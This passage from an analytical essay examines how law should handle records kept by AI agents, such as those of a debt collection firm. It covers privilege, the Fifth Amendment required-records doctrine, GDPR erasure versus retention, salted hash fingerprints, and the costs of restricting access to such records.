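A better rule would treat asking an agent for legal advice differently from acting on it. If a manager asks whether the firm may sue over old car loans and then does nothing, outsiders have little reason to read the exchange. Once the agent sends a thousand letters based on the answer, the analysis behind them should be open to review. This gives an agent's advice less protection than a lawyer's, which stays privileged even after the client acts on it. The difference is justifiable because a lawyer, unlike an agent, can lose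 her licence for helping a client break the law.

### Records the law orders people to keep

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets a person refuse to testify against herself. In *Shapiro v United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this privilege doesn't cover records the law requires a business to keep. Shapiro, a fruit wholesaler suspected of breaking wartime price controls, had claimed the privilege when officials demanded his usual sales records, which the rules required him to keep.

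Twenty years later the Court set three conditions: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the person customarily keeps, and they must have some public aspect. In a companion case, it let a gambler refuse to register and pay a tax on betting because the law was aimed at people already suspected of crimes.

Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so none of this would help the debt collection firm, but it matters for a citizen whose own agent files her taxes. If a new law required every personal agent to record its user's instructions and its own reasons, prosecutors would argue that she has to hand over those records. She could answer that people don't customarily keep transcripts of their private deliberations. Her argument would be stronger if the law required records only when an agent suspected that an instruction was illegal, since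 that would single out suspects much as the betting tax did.

Without such a law, she may be somewhat better protected. The contents of papers a person wrote voluntarily aren't privileged, but she can sometimes refuse to produce them if doing so would admit that they exist and are hers. That protection doesn't apply when the government seizes the papers under a warrant, as it did with Heppner's documents. Requiring records therefore raises serious constitutional problems for individuals but few for firms.

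### Erasure and retention in Europe

European data protection law is in tension with a duty to keep records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Article 17 lets a person demand erasure once the data is no longer necessary.

Suppose the firm also collects debts in Germany, and a consumer there asks it to erase her file. Article 17 makes an exception for data that EU or national law requires the firm to keep. German commercial law requires businesses to keep copies of the letters they send for six years, so the firm keeps the letter. Another exception covers data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, so the firm can also keep the log while she could still sue. But if the agent also opened a note about her divorce that had nothing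 to do with the debt, neither exception clearly covers the note. The firm should have kept that note away from the agent.

The first exception covers only European law, so a company ordered by a New York judge to preserve deleted chats has to rely on the exception for legal claims or risk breaking one law to obey another. The EU AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

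Some designers hope to avoid the conflict by keeping only a fingerprint of the data. Brian Kuan's halo-record, the logging tool described earlier, works largely this way. The approach solves one problem with simple hash chains, where erasing an entry's text means nobody can recompute its fingerprint, so a lawful erasure looks like tampering. If the firm stores the text separately and chains only its fingerprint, it can delete the text and still verify the chain.

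A fingerprint can reveal the text, though, if there are few possible texts. A single graphics card can compute the fingerprints of all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within seconds and look for the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each text before taking its fingerprint, and to keep the salt secret. If the text and the salt are both deleted, nobody can realistically trace the fingerprint back to the text.

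European regulators have generally treated fingerprints of personal data as pseudonymised personal data, to which the GDPR still applies. The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible view in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, holding that whether pseudonymised data counts as personal depends on whether the holder could reasonably identify the person. An outside witness that holds only salted fingerprints therefore probably has no personal data, but the firm does as long as it keeps the text or the salt.

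None of this resolves the main conflict, because a reviewer can't recover an erased payment history from its fingerprint. Someone still has to decide how long the firm needs to keep the text itself. A sensible period would be the time in which the consumer can sue or the regulator can act, plus a few months. The firm would then delete everything except the fingerprint and anonymous totals.

### Does disclosure make records worse?

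People who expect an opponent to read their files may write less, or write with that reader in mind. The dissenting judges in the Textron case worried that lawyers would stop putting candid estimates on paper. If the same happened with AI agents, disclosing their records more widely would reduce what reviewers could learn from them.

The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Until 1993, most members didn't know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. Congress then found out, and the committee agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared what members said before and after, using software that sorts speech by topic. Newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, came better prepared and used more data, but they also became more conformist. The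 researchers judged the improvement in preparation to be the larger effect. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) studied the same change and found that members voiced disagreement less often afterward.

Timing matters as well. In a 1999 review of psychology experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people tended to think more carefully and self-critically if they learned before making up their minds that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who learned this after committing themselves mostly looked for arguments to defend their decision. A language model may not respond in the same way, but its designers and managers probably will.

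Files can also fill up with text that nobody thought about. At a San Francisco hospital, Michael Wang and colleagues (2017) traced the source of the text in 23,630 doctors' notes. Doctors had typed only 18% of it. They had copied 46% from elsewhere, and software had imported the other 36%. Doctors may copy text because they fear lawsuits, but they also do it to save time and to support their bills. Readers then have to search for what was written about the patient that day.

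The fear that disclosure discourages candid records is sometimes exaggerated. When researchers at University College London interviewed British officials about the Freedom of Information Act in 2010, they found little evidence that it had made officials write less down, except in a few politically sensitive cases. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee candour. In a plan for Krafton that nobody expected a judge to read, ChatGPT advised the company to log all communications and prepare systematic materials for its legal defence.

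If an AI agent's records may be disclosed, the risk is that whoever configures the agent will make it record less, not that the agent will do so on its own. A debt collector can turn off the statement of reasons for a million letters with one setting, which a hospital can't do with its doctors' notes, or instruct the agent never to mention doubt. Rules on access therefore need to be paired with a rule on the minimum content of records. If the law requires the agent to record contrary authority, the firm can't lawfully respond to disclosure by leaving it out.

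### Limiting access, and what it costs the injured

Section 105(b)(5) of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes documents prepared for the audit board's inspections, and the board's own deliberations, confidential and immune from civil discovery. The board can share them with the SEC and certain other authorities, but not with investors. An investor who sues can usually still get the auditor's working papers, because the auditor would have created those even without an inspection. Another provision keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

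Applying this to debt letters would let the firm talk openly with inspectors about its agent's faults. A consumer could still get her own file in a lawsuit, but not the inspectors' finding that the agent had misread the law in 400 other cases, so she would have to pay an expert to discover it again. Consumers who never suspected anything would lose more, because they might never learn that they had reason to ask. Shareholders may already be in this position, since the board's public reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient. A regulator of AI agents could avoid this problem by requiring the firm to notify everyone who received a faulty letter, even if the inspection report stays secret.

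Access to airline pilots' cockpit recordings is more tightly restricted. A recorder captures everything the pilots say, and after an accident the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listens to it. By law the board may release the relevant parts of a transcript but not the recording. A party to a lawsuit can get more only if a judge first examines the material in private and finds that a fair trial requires it. The NTSB's report can't be used in a suit for damages, and the aviation regulator does not use the recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

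The equivalent for an AI agent would let the regulator use the whole statement of reasons to find faults but not to punish them, and would give the consumer only a summary. How much the consumer would lose by not seeing the full statement depends on what she has to prove. The letter and the payment dates are enough to prove a breach of Regulation F. But a woman who suspects that an agent refused her a loan because of her sex has to prove why it refused, so most of her case depends on the reasons. Barring the regulator from using the statement to punish faults also removes much of the deterrent. Pilots have a strong reason to avoid crashes even without the threat of a fine, but a debt collector doesn't suffer when its letter frightens someone.

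Sealed custody protects everyone until there is a dispute. The custodian and the separate keyholder open the encrypted file only when a court or regulator orders it. The injured person loses time, and she has to persuade a judge to open a file whose contents she doesn't know. Most recipients of an unlawful letter won't try. The law could reduce this problem by letting her open her own file without giving a reason.

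With redaction, the firm hands over the file but blacks out other people's details and sometimes its own legal analysis. This works well for protecting third parties, because a lawyer who needs 500 similar files to show a pattern rarely needs the names. But the firm usually does the redacting, and it may remove too much. A reader who can't see which state a debtor lived in can't tell whether the debt had expired. Replacing each name with a consistent code and leaving dates and states visible preserves most of the pattern, though someone might still work out who the people are.

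Courts already grant access in stages and require a reason for each one. In *Warner*, the plaintiff had the names of everyone interviewed in her employer's internal investigations and wanted the two investigation reports. Judge Patti read the reports privately, decided that they were privileged and withheld them from her. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice approved a similar method in a case about a phone company that refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. If a company says that explaining such a decision would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

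For debt letters, the consumer could get her own log, letter and payment history on request. She would get the statement of reasons once she had shown that the letter was probably unlawful, and redacted files on other consumers once a judge had found signs of a repeated error. The regulator could read any file at any time. A consumer whose own file looks harmless would lose, because the evidence that her case belongs to a pattern is in files she can't see yet. She would depend on the regulator to look for the pattern and tell her if it found one.
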